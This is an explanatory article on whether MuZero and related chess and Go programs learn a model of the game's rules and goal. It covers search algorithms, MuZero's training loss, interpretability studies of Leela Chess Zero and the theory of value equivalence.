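# Chess engines without built-in rules: do MuZero and similar systems learn a model of the game and its goal?

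## What the question is, and the background it needs

MuZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2019. It plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level without a program of the rules to consult while it looks ahead. Earlier chess engines used such a program to work out where the pieces would stand after each move in a line of play. MuZero instead uses a neural network that learned, through training, to do that work or some substitute for it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, found that MuZero matched the playing strength of AlphaZero, its predecessor at DeepMind, which did have the rules.

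Playing strength alone does not show what the network has learned. MuZero represents a position internally as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and nothing in training requires those numbers to match the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. The invented rules might be the rules of chess in another notation. They might instead capture only enough of the board to predict who will win and which move is good. Or the network might mostly have learned habits of good play. It is similarly unclear what MuZero has learned about the goal. People readily describe it as trying to win, which fits both a program with some internal notion of checkmate and one that only steers towards positions resembling past wins.

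### How an ordinary engine uses the rules

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic chess engine as a search function joined to an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead, as a human player does, and the evaluation function scores how good a position is. Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both functions rely on a rule program, which lists the legal moves in a position, updates the board after each move, and recognises when the game is over and who has won.

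A position in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these jobs. White's only winning move is knight to g6, where a black pawn can take the knight. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. A move here always means one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move, so this line is three moves long. It is also the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. An engine can find this win without any chess judgement. It makes the knight move on an internal copy of the board, lists Black's replies, makes the capture, and then tries White's moves in turn until it reaches the rook move, where the rule program finds that the black king is under attack and no legal move rescues it.

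Play from most positions does not end within three moves, so the search has to stop early and use an evaluation function to score the positions it has reached. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Stockfish added up handcrafted features of the position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. A minimax search then carried these scores back from the end of each line to the current position, assuming that each side picks its best move. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second. The rules are separate from the evaluation in such an engine, so bad weights will make it play badly but cannot make it play an illegal move.

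### AlphaZero: a rule program and a trained network

AlphaZero keeps the rule program and replaces the handcrafted judgement with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is a number between -1 and +1 that predicts the final result for the player to move. In the example above, a good policy puts most of its probability on knight to g6, and a good value is close to +1.

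Reward is the score the environment gives, and in chess it comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and -1 for a loss. The knight move and Black's capture therefore earn no reward, while the rook move, which wins the game, earns +1. Value is a forecast of this final reward, and it can be wrong.

The network learns both outputs from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. Its settings are random at first, so the early games are close to nonsense, but the rule program can still score how each one ended. If *v* is the value the network predicted for a position and *z* is the result of that game, training adjusts the network to shrink (*z* − *v*)². A second term moves the policy towards the moves that the look-ahead search ranked highest. The improved network then plays the next games. Silver and colleagues ran this for 44 million games of chess, which took nine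 hours on a very large number of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat explains that minimax tries every move, because a harmless-looking move may lead to an attack, whereas Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out. AlphaZero looked at only 80,000 positions a second. It builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations, 800 for each move during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have had few visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into every move along the path. After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

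Suppose the network's policy gives knight to g6 a low probability because the move appears to lose a knight. Early simulations then mostly try other moves. Eventually one tries the knight move, a later one extends the line to the capture, and a still later one reaches rook to h4. There the rule program reports checkmate, and the search records a win in place of the network's guess. The search uses this result to update the earlier moves in the line, more simulations follow it, and knight to g6 ends up with the most visits. Training would then shift the policy towards the knight move, so the next search would start with a higher probability for it.

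The correction depends on knowing exactly what follows each move and when the game has ended. In MuZero, that knowledge also has to come from a learned network, the dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state. The search starts from the real board but represents every later position only as a hidden state.

### Three meanings of "a model of the game"

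In the most demanding sense, a model of the game is a simulator. It could, in principle, reproduce the position after any sequence of moves and list the legal moves there. After a white knight moves to g6 and a black pawn captures it, the simulator would show the pawn on g6 and the knight gone from the board. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses "world model" in roughly this sense, for a learned system that predicts the results of possible actions so that an agent can evaluate plans before acting. The rule program in a conventional chess engine is a complete simulator, but it is handwritten rather than learned.

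A model can also be much more selective and predict only what bears on the result. Such a model would give the right value after the knight move and the capture, and would favour the rook move next, but it might keep no record of an idle pawn on the far side of the board. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same values as the real environment, whatever else it leaves out. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language account of the program, gives the example that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops. It is less clear how much of a chess position a program could safely leave out, since an idle pawn may decide the game 30 moves later.

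The last possibility is that the program only maps positions to good moves, without a model of the game. It recognises a pattern (an exposed king, a rook with access to the h-file) and plays knight to g6 without representing anything that comes after it. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a policy can be very strong by itself. The policy network that Jenner and colleagues study has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without using search. They ask whether the network has learned to look ahead internally, which its rating alone does not show.

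Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use a simpler game, tic-tac-toe, to argue that whether a system has a model depends on how it works inside. A program could predict every next board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to call that table a model of the game. They add that people often really want to know whether good performance will carry over to unfamiliar cases. They also distinguish representing the current state of the world from simulating the effects of actions on it, and they define only the former. This distinction matters for chess because a network might represent the current board clearly and still have no way to work out the board two moves later.

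The question is still open, even though MuZero's designers call one part of the program a model. They chose where that part sits and what it has to predict, but its contents came from training. More than one of the three descriptions could also fit the same network. It could track some features of the board, drop others and fall back on familiar patterns when a position gets complicated.

### Three meanings of "having the goal"

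In the weakest sense, a chess program has the goal of winning because it was rewarded for winning during training. The reward is outside the network. DeepMind chose it, the environment computes it from the finished game, and training uses it to adjust the network. Removing the reward after training does not affect how well the program plays.

The learned value estimate is inside the system and directly affects its choices, because the tree search favors moves that lead to high values. This is a stronger reason to say that the system has a goal. But the value is a single number that is high for positions from which the program tends to win, and it need not contain any description of what counts as a win.

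A goal representation would be an internal description of the outcome sought, which the system uses to choose its moves and which could in principle be replaced with another. If the object of chess changed so that the first player to promote a pawn wins, a program with a goal representation could swap in the new outcome and keep using what it knows about how the pieces move. A program with only a value estimate would have to train again. Reversing its values could make it lose on purpose, but they carry no separate information about promotion. In an ordinary engine, a programmer could easily make part of this change by editing the test for the end of the game. The search would then find short wins under the new object at once, though the handcrafted evaluation would mislead it in longer games.

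We know MuZero has a reward and a value estimate because its designers built them in. Whether it has a goal representation is an empirical question, as are most questions about its model.

### Looking inside a network

One of the two methods that supply most of the evidence is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. To find out whether a network represents which piece is on g6, they run the network on many thousands of positions, save its internal numbers, and train the probe to predict the piece from them. They then test the probe on positions that were not used in training. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it only adds up the numbers with different weights, because a more complex probe might compute the answer itself.

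A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal numbers fall into two halves, where one half holds a model of the world and the final stage reads only the other. A probe would find the model even though it has no effect on what the network does. In chess, the network's input already spells out the board, so finding the current position in its early stages does not show that it has learned anything. Li and colleagues count a model as learned only if an equally simple probe cannot read the same information straight from the input. A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, because the network may store it in a form that the probe cannot read. Probing studies had found many kinds of information inside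 networks by 2019, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care about what to conclude from its presence alone.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information held in one of its parts. Jenner and colleagues take a position such as the one with the knight and make a second version with a small change, here on the square h6. They run the network on both, then run it on the original again while overwriting one part of its internal numbers with the corresponding part from the changed version. If the probability of knight to g6 falls sharply, that part held information the network needed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying from the changed run into the original shows what is necessary for the behaviour, while copying the other way shows what is sufficient to restore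 it. If two parts of the network can each do the same job, overwriting only one changes nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The results also hold only for the kinds of input that the researchers compared.

### Leela Chess Zero

Most experiments of this sort on chess use Leela Chess Zero (usually just Leela), not MuZero. Leela is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, with a neural network, a Monte Carlo tree search and training on games against itself. Anyone can download its networks and examine them, whereas DeepMind's paper on MuZero came with pseudocode. Leela's recent networks are also convenient to study because they are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and keep a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. A researcher can therefore patch the numbers for g6 and leave those for the other squares alone.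 The version in Jenner and colleagues' experiments has 15 layers and 109 million adjustable numbers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break a newer version down into small features and trace how these combine to produce a move.

Leela's search uses the rules of chess. According to the *Alphazero Primer* in Lc0's documentation, every node in its search tree is an actual chess position and every branch is a legal move. The engine masks out illegal moves, and if a line ends in checkmate, it assigns the result without using the network. Leela's network never has to keep track of a game, because the rule program gives it the correct board after each imagined move. MuZero's network receives the real board once, at the start of the search, and then works only from its own hidden states. A finding about how Leela's network judges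 a position may well hold for the part of MuZero that judges positions. It is much weaker evidence about MuZero's dynamics function, which has no counterpart in Leela.

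## How MuZero learns chess, and what it is still told

MuZero's network has three parts, and only the first of them ever receives a real chess position. Schrittwieser and colleagues write the parts as functions:

- *s*⁰ = *h*(observations). The representation function *h* takes the observations, which in chess are the current and recent board positions, and returns the first hidden state, *s*⁰.
- (*r*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*). The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state *s* and a move *a*, and returns a predicted reward *r* and the next hidden state *s*′.
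- (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The prediction function *f* takes any hidden state and returns a policy *p* and a value *v*.

AlphaZero had no counterpart to *g*, and its single network combined the roles of *h* and *f*. To evaluate a position three moves into an imagined line, MuZero applies *h* to the real board, then *g* once for each move, and then *f* to the resulting hidden state.

In chess the hidden state has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. The functions *h* and *g* are each a stack of 16 blocks, a design that comes from image recognition. The layers in these blocks update each square's numbers using the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The hidden state therefore keeps the shape of a chessboard, although the 256 numbers for a square need not describe the piece on it.

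### Choosing a move

Like AlphaZero, MuZero learns from games against itself and chooses every move in them with a tree search of 800 simulations. The search begins by applying *h* to the real board, which gives the hidden state at the root of the tree. At every point in the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *P* × *C* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, *P* is the move's probability under the policy, and *N* is the number of simulations that have already tried it. *T* is the sum of *N* over all moves from the same position. *C* is 1.25 + log((*T* + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises from about 1.25 when *T* is 0 to about 1.29 when *T* is 800. The search rescales *Q* to run from 0, the lowest value found anywhere in the tree so far, to 1, the highest, so a *Q* of 0.50 does not mean an even chance of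 winning.

Suppose that a position has two candidate moves, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Eight simulations have tried the first move and found an average value of 0.50. Two have tried the second and found 0.60. *T* is then 10, and its square root is about 3.16:

- First move: 0.50 + 0.7 × 1.25 × 3.16 / 9 ≈ 0.81
- Second move: 0.60 + 0.3 × 1.25 × 3.16 / 3 ≈ 1.00

The next simulation tries the second move, although the policy prefers the first. The second move has the better average, and its bonus is also larger because the search has hardly visited it. The bonus shrinks with each visit, so if both averages stayed the same, the second move would get three simulations in a row before the first had the higher score again.

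A simulation ends when it reaches a move that no earlier simulation has tried from that point. The search applies *g* to the stored hidden state and the new move, applies *f* to the result, and adds the new hidden state to the tree with its policy and value. It then updates the average value of every move along the path, changing the sign between White's turns and Black's. One simulation needs at most one pass through *g* and one through *f*, because the tree already holds the hidden states for the earlier moves.

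After 800 simulations, the visit counts at the root form what Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search policy, π. If 600 simulations went through knight to g6 in the example from the previous section, π gives that move a probability of 0.75. In training, the program draws its early moves at random in proportion to the visits and adds noise to the probabilities at the root. This makes the games more varied and gives a chance to moves that the policy underrates.

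An ordinary rule program runs the real game and makes MuZero's chosen move on the board. MuZero then starts a new search by applying *h* to the new position. An error in a predicted line can therefore lead to a bad move, but it cannot carry over into the next search, because that search starts from the correct position.

### Learning from the finished game

When a game ends, the training program stores the positions, the moves, the search policy at each turn and the result. It keeps the most recent million games and picks positions from them at random. From each chosen position it unrolls the model for five moves by applying *g* five times, each time with the next move from the stored game.

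For the earlier position with the winning knight move, the training program gives *h* the real board and gets a hidden state. It then applies *g* three times, with knight to g6, Black's capture, and rook to h4, and it applies *f* at the start and after each move. During the game, MuZero searched from the real board before the capture and before the rook move, and those searches supply the policies that *f* should have predicted. The game's result supplies the value, which is +1 where White is to move and -1 where Black is. The game ended after three moves, so the last two steps of the unroll go past checkmate. For those steps, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the final position as one that never changes, so that the network learns to keep predicting the same value.

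The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one chosen position it is a sum over the starting point and the five unrolled moves, numbered *k* = 0 to 5:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + penalty on large weights

The reward error measures how far the reward that *g* predicted was from the one the environment gave. It matters in the Atari video games that Schrittwieser and colleagues also used to test MuZero, because points arrive throughout play. They drop this term for chess, Go and shogi because no reward comes before the end of the game, and the value error already covers the result. The reward output of *g* is therefore not trained in chess, which bears on whether the network represents winning.

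The value error is (*z* − *v*)², as in AlphaZero. If White wins and the network predicted 0.2, the error is 0.64. If it predicted 0.9, the error is 0.01.

The policy error is −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), summed over all moves *a*. It is smallest when the predicted policy *p* equals the search policy π. Suppose the search gave 90% of its visits to the knight move and 10% to one other move, while the network had predicted 30% and 70%. The error is about 1.12, and it would fall to about 0.33 if the prediction matched the search. The last term is a small penalty on the size of the network's adjustable numbers and is unrelated to chess.

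Only six value errors and six policy errors therefore train the model on each chosen position. The prediction after the fifth move depends on one pass through *h*, five through *g* and one through *f*, so an error in that prediction leads to adjustments in all three functions. The training program halves the adjustment signal each time it passes back through *g*, which keeps the signal's total effect on *g* roughly constant however many moves the unroll covers.

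The stored game also contains the real boards after each of the five moves, but the unroll does not use them. No term in the loss compares the hidden state after Black's capture with the real board, which now has a black pawn on g6. If *g* failed to encode that pawn, the loss would rise only if a value or policy prediction became worse as a result.

Most of the training signal also comes from the network itself. The policy target is the result of a search that uses the network's own values and policies. Replying to a reader's comment on his blog post *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020), one of MuZero's designers, agreed that the network helps produce the target it is trained on. He explained that the target is still useful because the search combines many value estimates and so arrives at a better policy than the network's first guess. Information about actual chess enters this loop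 only through the moves that the rule program permits and the results of finished games.

### Where AlphaZero used the rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three uses of the rules inside AlphaZero's search. The first is working out the position after a move. AlphaZero used a rule program that did this perfectly, and MuZero replaces that program with its dynamics function.

AlphaZero also used the rules to list the legal moves at every position in the tree and set the probability of all other moves to zero. MuZero does this only at the root, where it can get the list from the real game. Deeper in the tree it relies on the policy, and Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. Illegal moves receive no visits at the root, so in every training position the loss pushes their probability toward zero.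 A learned probability can be very small without being exactly zero, so the search could still occasionally follow an illegal move. The dynamics function would then return a hidden state for that move, although no training game showed what should come next.

The third use is recognising the end of the game. AlphaZero's search stopped a line there and recorded the true result, but MuZero's search does not stop. After rook to h4 in the knight example, MuZero records the value *f* predicts, which may be very close to a win. Later simulations can try further "moves" after the mate, and the training on positions past the end is supposed to keep the value steady when they do.

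MuZero therefore has one learned model where AlphaZero had three exact procedures. It replaces only one of them with a separate step, calling *g* instead of making a move on the board. The search has no separate step to test whether a move is legal or whether the game is over, so any knowledge of these things has to appear in the policy and the value.

### What MuZero still receives

Outside the search, MuZero depends on a good deal of information that its designers or the rule program supply.

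- **The board, piece by piece.** MuZero does not have to learn to recognise a knight from a picture. Lc0's primer describes the AlphaZero input that MuZero's resembles: 12 grids of zeros and ones, one for each type of piece in each colour, with further grids for such things as castling rights and whose turn it is.
- **A hundred past positions.** AlphaZero received eight. Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the number for chess "to allow correct prediction of draws". A player can claim a draw after 50 turns by each side, or 100 moves in the sense used here, without a capture or a pawn move. A player can also claim one when the same position occurs for the third time. Neither kind of draw is visible from a single board.
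- **A code for moves.** MuZero describes each chess move to *g* with eight grids. One marks the square that the piece leaves, one marks the square where it arrives, and one records whether that square is on the board at all. The other five give the type of promotion, if any.
- **The legal moves at the root.** Before each real move, the rule program supplies the list from which MuZero chooses.
- **The end of the game and the result.** The rule program stops each training game and scores it.
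- **The alternation of turns.** The search assumes two players with opposed interests who move in turn. The general equations in the paper leave out the change of sign that this requires, but a chess search that always picks the highest score could not work without it.

The training set-up also contains knowledge about the game's rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues specify that a board game has no rewards before the end and that a late win is worth as much as an early one. For Atari games, they allow rewards at any time and give later ones slightly less weight.

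The code for moves is probably the most informative of these items. A program that knew nothing else about chess could use it to update the board correctly after an ordinary move, by emptying the starting square and putting the piece on the arrival square. This also works for ordinary captures if the new piece replaces the old one. The code does not record the rook's move in castling, or the removal of a pawn captured en passant, which is not on the arrival square. The dynamics function has to learn these from their effects on later play. The code for Go is sparser, marking only the point where the player puts a stone and not which stones come off the board.

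MuZero is never given the rules for how a bishop moves or the definitions of check and checkmate, although the list of legal moves at the root of its search reflects them in each position.

### How far "without rules" holds

Schrittwieser and colleagues write in their 2020 account for a general audience that MuZero masters its games "without needing to be told the rules". They make a stronger claim in the technical paper, that it achieves superhuman play without any knowledge of the game rules. The first statement is fair if it means that nobody gave MuZero a rulebook. The second is too strong as a description of the whole system, because a complete program of the rules runs every training game, filters the available moves and supplies the result.

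MuZero learns chess like a person playing with an arbiter who lists the legal moves at each turn, moves the pieces and says who has won, but explains nothing. The arbiter does not help when the person thinks ahead. To look ahead, MuZero therefore has to find a substitute for the rules, and "without rules" is accurate for that part of its work. The phrase does not describe the result, because a good enough substitute might contain most of the rules.

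MuZero may not need all of this help. In another reply to a reader, *MuZero Intuition* states that MuZero can work even when illegal moves are available to it, because it will learn that they lead to a low value and avoid them. The reply gives no results for chess. The rule program would still have to detect and penalise each illegal move, so MuZero would get the information about legality through the penalties instead.

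The Atari experiments are better evidence that the method can work with less information. MuZero received the last 32 screen images as raw colour values and the 18 possible joystick actions as numbers. Nothing in this input identified the objects on the screen or indicated what each action did. Schrittwieser and colleagues still report a median score of about 2,041% across 57 games, where 100% is the score of a human tester. A version of MuZero could probably learn chess from pictures of the board too, with more training, but they did not try this.

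In chess, MuZero had to learn by itself how a position changes over several moves, to the extent that this affects the policy and the value. It did not discover that there are six types of piece, that a move takes a piece from one square to another, or that only the final result counts. This information was supplied, which limits what one can conclude from the system's success.

### Playing strength

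Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate copy of MuZero for each board game. Training took a million steps, each using 2,048 starting positions, or about two billion in total. Each starting position provided six sets of targets because of the unroll. The self-play machines received a new version of the network every 1,000 steps. For each game, 1,000 of Google's specialised chips (third-generation TPUs) played the training games and another 16 trained the network.

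AlphaZero's training was on a similar scale. Silver and colleagues trained it for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion in total, using 5,000 first-generation chips for self-play and 64 second-generation chips for training. MuZero used chips of a different generation, so the chip counts do not show which program needed more computation.

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. A lead of 100 points, for example, predicts a score of about 64%. Both programs used 800 simulations per move, which takes about a tenth of a second. MuZero's rating rose during training until it matched AlphaZero's in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

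The results are rating curves over the course of training. They don't include a long match at slow speed, such as AlphaZero's 100 games against Stockfish, so the claim of equal strength in chess rests on fast games. The result is still strong, because if the dynamics function was often wrong about what follows a move, a search that relies on it should have lost to one with exact rules. In Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the thinking time, the learned model performed about as well as the exact one in much longer searches.

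In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, although each evaluation passes through 16 network blocks instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test the reason directly, but they suggest that MuZero may be storing computation in the search tree and using each further application of *g* "to gain a deeper understanding of the position". MuZero's network can reuse its earlier analysis of a position because it builds each hidden state from the last one, whereas AlphaZero's network evaluates every board from scratch. If they are right, the hidden states contain some analysis of the game as well as, or in place of, the position of the pieces.

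### Successors, and the engines of 2026

Most of the later versions of MuZero deal with problems that chess does not have. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several. Sampled MuZero can handle very large or continuous sets of actions, such as a robot arm's possible movements, by considering only a sample of them. Stochastic MuZero adds chance events. *LightZero* (2023), a software benchmark for programs of this kind, notes that Stochastic MuZero matches or exceeds earlier results in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, while keeping the original MuZero's superhuman level in Go. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search picks moves so that it still improves on the policy when there is time for only a few simulations.

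Games with hidden information took longer to handle. *SkyNet*, a program for card games and similar settings, has to plan without knowing what the other players hold. According to *SkyNet* (2026), neither the original MuZero nor its extensions for chance, small search budgets and outdated training targets address this problem.

Of MuZero's successors, EfficientZero (2021) matters most for what a learned model contains. It adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the hidden state that the dynamics function predicts for the next step and the one that the representation function *h* computes from the real next observation. In chess, the hidden state predicted after an imagined knight to g6 would have to resemble the one that *h* computes from the actual board with the knight on g6. The original MuZero has no such requirement. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) credits this self-supervision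 for EfficientZero's superhuman results in Atari after only two hours of play. The added term trains the dynamics function to keep track of everything that *h* records, but this does not guarantee a complete board, because *h* is also learned and could leave out details of the position.

MuZero has also been used commercially to compress video streams, as *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) mentions. Computer chess has taken a different direction. Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in April 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Other strong entrants included Leela, Torch, PlentyChess and Integral.

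None of these engines appears to use a learned model in place of the rules. Stockfish and Leela, the two with the longest record at the top, rely on exact rules in their search and learn how to judge a position. Stockfish has replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish project trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by one of Leela's networks.

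Chess engines probably use built-in rules for practical reasons. The rules are short, and a program can apply them exactly with very little computation. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. A dynamics function like MuZero's would need a pass through a large neural network for each new position in the search tree, and would sometimes get the position wrong.

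## The view that MuZero learns everything about the game that matters for play

MuZero's designers, Schrittwieser and colleagues, held that a model used for planning needs to keep only what planning requires. Earlier programs that learned a model usually trained it to predict the next observation, which in a video game means every pixel of the next screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that this uses most of a network's capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. They also object to learning a model separately from its use, because training then ignores which errors spoil a plan, and small errors can build up over a long line of play.

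MuZero is trained to make the predictions its search uses. Its hidden states are "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to those predictions, and the rules it learns internally need only make planning accurate.

This view is consistent with MuZero having learned a lot about the game. If almost everything on a chessboard can affect the result, a model that keeps whatever matters has to keep almost everything. The view therefore depends on an exact account of what a model can leave out without weakening play.

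### Value equivalence

That account is the theory of value equivalence. The idea goes back to the predictron, a 2017 program that predicted values without choosing actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a general definition. A model, in their sense, gives the reward for each move in each state and the probability of each state that could follow. Their definition compares two models by a one-step calculation:

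update(*s*) = average of [ *r* + γ × *v*(*s*′) ]

Here *s* is the current state, *r* is the reward for the next move, and *s*′ is the state that follows. The function *v* gives a number to every state. The average covers the moves that some policy might choose and the states that might result. The discount γ gives later rewards slightly less weight when it is below 1, but in chess it is 1.

Two models are value-equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if the update is the same in both for every state, policy and function. Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging either set can only reduce the number of models equivalent to the exact one, and that with all policies and all functions only the exact model is left. For example, take a function that is 1 on one particular board and 0 on every other. Apart from the reward, its update is the probability of reaching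 that board, so a model that gets every such update right has the rules right.

A model fitted to a smaller set can be simpler, and Grimm and colleagues tested whether that helps. They trained models on data from random play in small tasks, such as walking through four connected rooms and catching a falling object, and limited how complex the models could be. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially under the tightest limits. The result supports the designers' argument about wasted capacity, although these tasks are tiny compared with chess.

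### A game with four states

A one-player puzzle shows what a value-equivalent model can lack. The player first moves left to board A, right to board B, or down to board C. Boards A and B differ only in where an idle pawn stands. Any move from A or B wins (+1), and any move from C loses (−1).

A complete simulator of this puzzle needs four states. A smaller model could use three by merging A and B into a single state, M.

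| First move | Real game | Merged model | Result | Result under the changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Board A | M | +1 | +1 |
| Right | Board B | M | +1 | −1 |
| Down | Board C | C | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that a policy moves left, right and down with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. The value of the start is then *a* + *b* − *c* in both the real game and the merged model. A search in the merged model learns to avoid moving down and wins every game. But M contains no information about which board the player has reached, so a probe could predict the pawn's square from it no better than chance.

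The merger is safe because A and B have the same value whatever the player does next. Equal values under best play would not be enough. If one move won on board A and a different move won on board B, both boards would be worth +1 to a perfect player, but a player who could not tell them apart would sometimes choose the wrong move.

If the reward is changed so that board B loses, moving left is still worth +1, but moving right is worth −1. The merged model cannot represent this difference, because both moves lead to M and M has only one value. If the program retrains its value prediction on equal numbers of games through A and B, the squared error is smallest when M's value is 0. The search still avoids C, but it rates left and right equally. The program therefore wins half its games and averages 0, although always moving left would average +1.

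The four-state simulator needs only the new scores to find the right move, whereas the merged model has to learn the transitions again. The merged model omits the difference between A and B, which did not matter for the original objective but is essential for the new one. The changed reward adds a function that gives A and B different numbers, so the merged model is not value-equivalent for the larger set of functions.

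### What MuZero's training asks for

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) brings the theory closer to MuZero. A model has proper value equivalence for a chosen set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the real environment, from every state. Because the definition compares only the policies' true values, not arbitrary functions, more than one model can qualify even when the set contains every possible policy.

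Grimm and colleagues prove that a feature of the state can behave in any way in these models if it never affects any value. They also prove that if a model gets the values of all policies right, the best policy in the model is also a best policy in the real environment.

They use the four rooms to show how strange such a model can be. A model drawn at random from the qualifying ones had the right value for every policy, even though it contained many diagonal steps that the real environment forbids, because the errors balanced out. A program could therefore plan perfectly in a model that breaks the rules of its game, so perfect play would not show that the model contains those rules.

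The link to MuZero is an inequality. For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, which keeps the value and reward errors and leaves out the policy error, Grimm and colleagues show that

constant × (average MuZero loss) ≥ (error in proper value equivalence)²

If training drives the loss to zero, the error on the right must go to zero too. This explains why MuZero's training should produce a model that is good for planning, but it falls short of a guarantee for chess:

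- The inequality covers only the policy that played the training games. The guarantee of optimal planning needs every policy that always makes a definite choice. If the set lacks even one of these, and that one happens to be the only best policy, the model can lead to worse play.
- The proof assumes that the largest error in the value prediction is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error. A chess network that judges most positions well and a few very badly would strain this assumption.
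- The discount must be below 1. The constant involves a division by 1 − γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps of real play behind each value target, and at chess's discount of 1 this means dividing by zero.

Grimm and colleagues also tried widening the set of policies by storing earlier policies during training and adding a loss term for those policies' values. This gave a small but significant improvement over their basic MuZero across 57 Atari games. The result fits the theory, since planning requires a model that predicts values accurately for more than one policy. The next section examines whether trained models actually reach value equivalence.

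A model that must predict the value of every policy correctly could drop very little of a chess position. Even an idle pawn's square affects the value of some policy, such as one that advances the pawn and promotes it. One exception is a king and bishop against a king. No sequence of moves leads to checkmate there, so a model could omit the positions of all three pieces and still predict every value correctly. A model that must be right only about a strong player's policy could drop much more, including pieces that matter only after moves such a player would never make.

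Training MuZero to predict a policy, however, discourages its model from merging positions that have equal values but different best moves, because merging them would increase the policy error. Grimm and colleagues count the components of the policy among the functions that MuZero's model has to get right. They suggest that this wider range of policies and functions may explain why MuZero outperforms earlier programs of its kind. But the policy targets do not determine the rules, because a legal move that the search hardly ever visits has a target close to zero, as does an illegal move.

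In one setting, predicting only results provably recovers the whole relevant state. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study systems that follow linear equations with random noise. The controller receives imperfect measurements and incurs a cost at each step. One of their methods closely resembles MuZero because it learns a representation by predicting total costs and the dynamics by predicting later costs. They prove that this method finds a nearly optimal controller from a single long run. The learned internal state approximates the best available estimate of the true state, apart from a rotation of the coordinates.

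The proof assumes that every part of the machine's state eventually affects the costs. Something similar is plausible for chess, where almost any piece can come to affect the result. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect MuZero to represent nearly the whole board. But chess is far from linear, and it gives one result per game instead of a cost at every step. Tian and colleagues also warn that rotating the coordinates can leave the costs unchanged, so a model trained to predict one step ahead may not use the same coordinates from one step to the next. They suggest predicting several steps ahead as one remedy. MuZero's five-move unroll is similar, though nobody designed it for this purpose.

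### Longer searches in Go

The strongest evidence for this view comes from an experiment in Go by Schrittwieser and colleagues. They varied how long the fully trained MuZero and AlphaZero could search, up to ten seconds. This was about 100 times longer than the searches in training and enough for roughly 80,000 simulations at the speed used in training. MuZero matched AlphaZero even in the longest searches, although only AlphaZero had a perfect simulator.

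Memorised moves cannot easily explain this gain from more thinking time. A program that has only stored a good reply for each kind of position gives the same reply after ten seconds as after a tenth of a second. To gain from more time, a program has to compare lines of play, and the comparison helps only if the hidden states at the ends of those lines contain information about the positions there. Few of those positions can have occurred in training. From an empty Go board there are about six trillion sequences of five moves, far more than the roughly two billion five-move continuations that MuZero was trained on.

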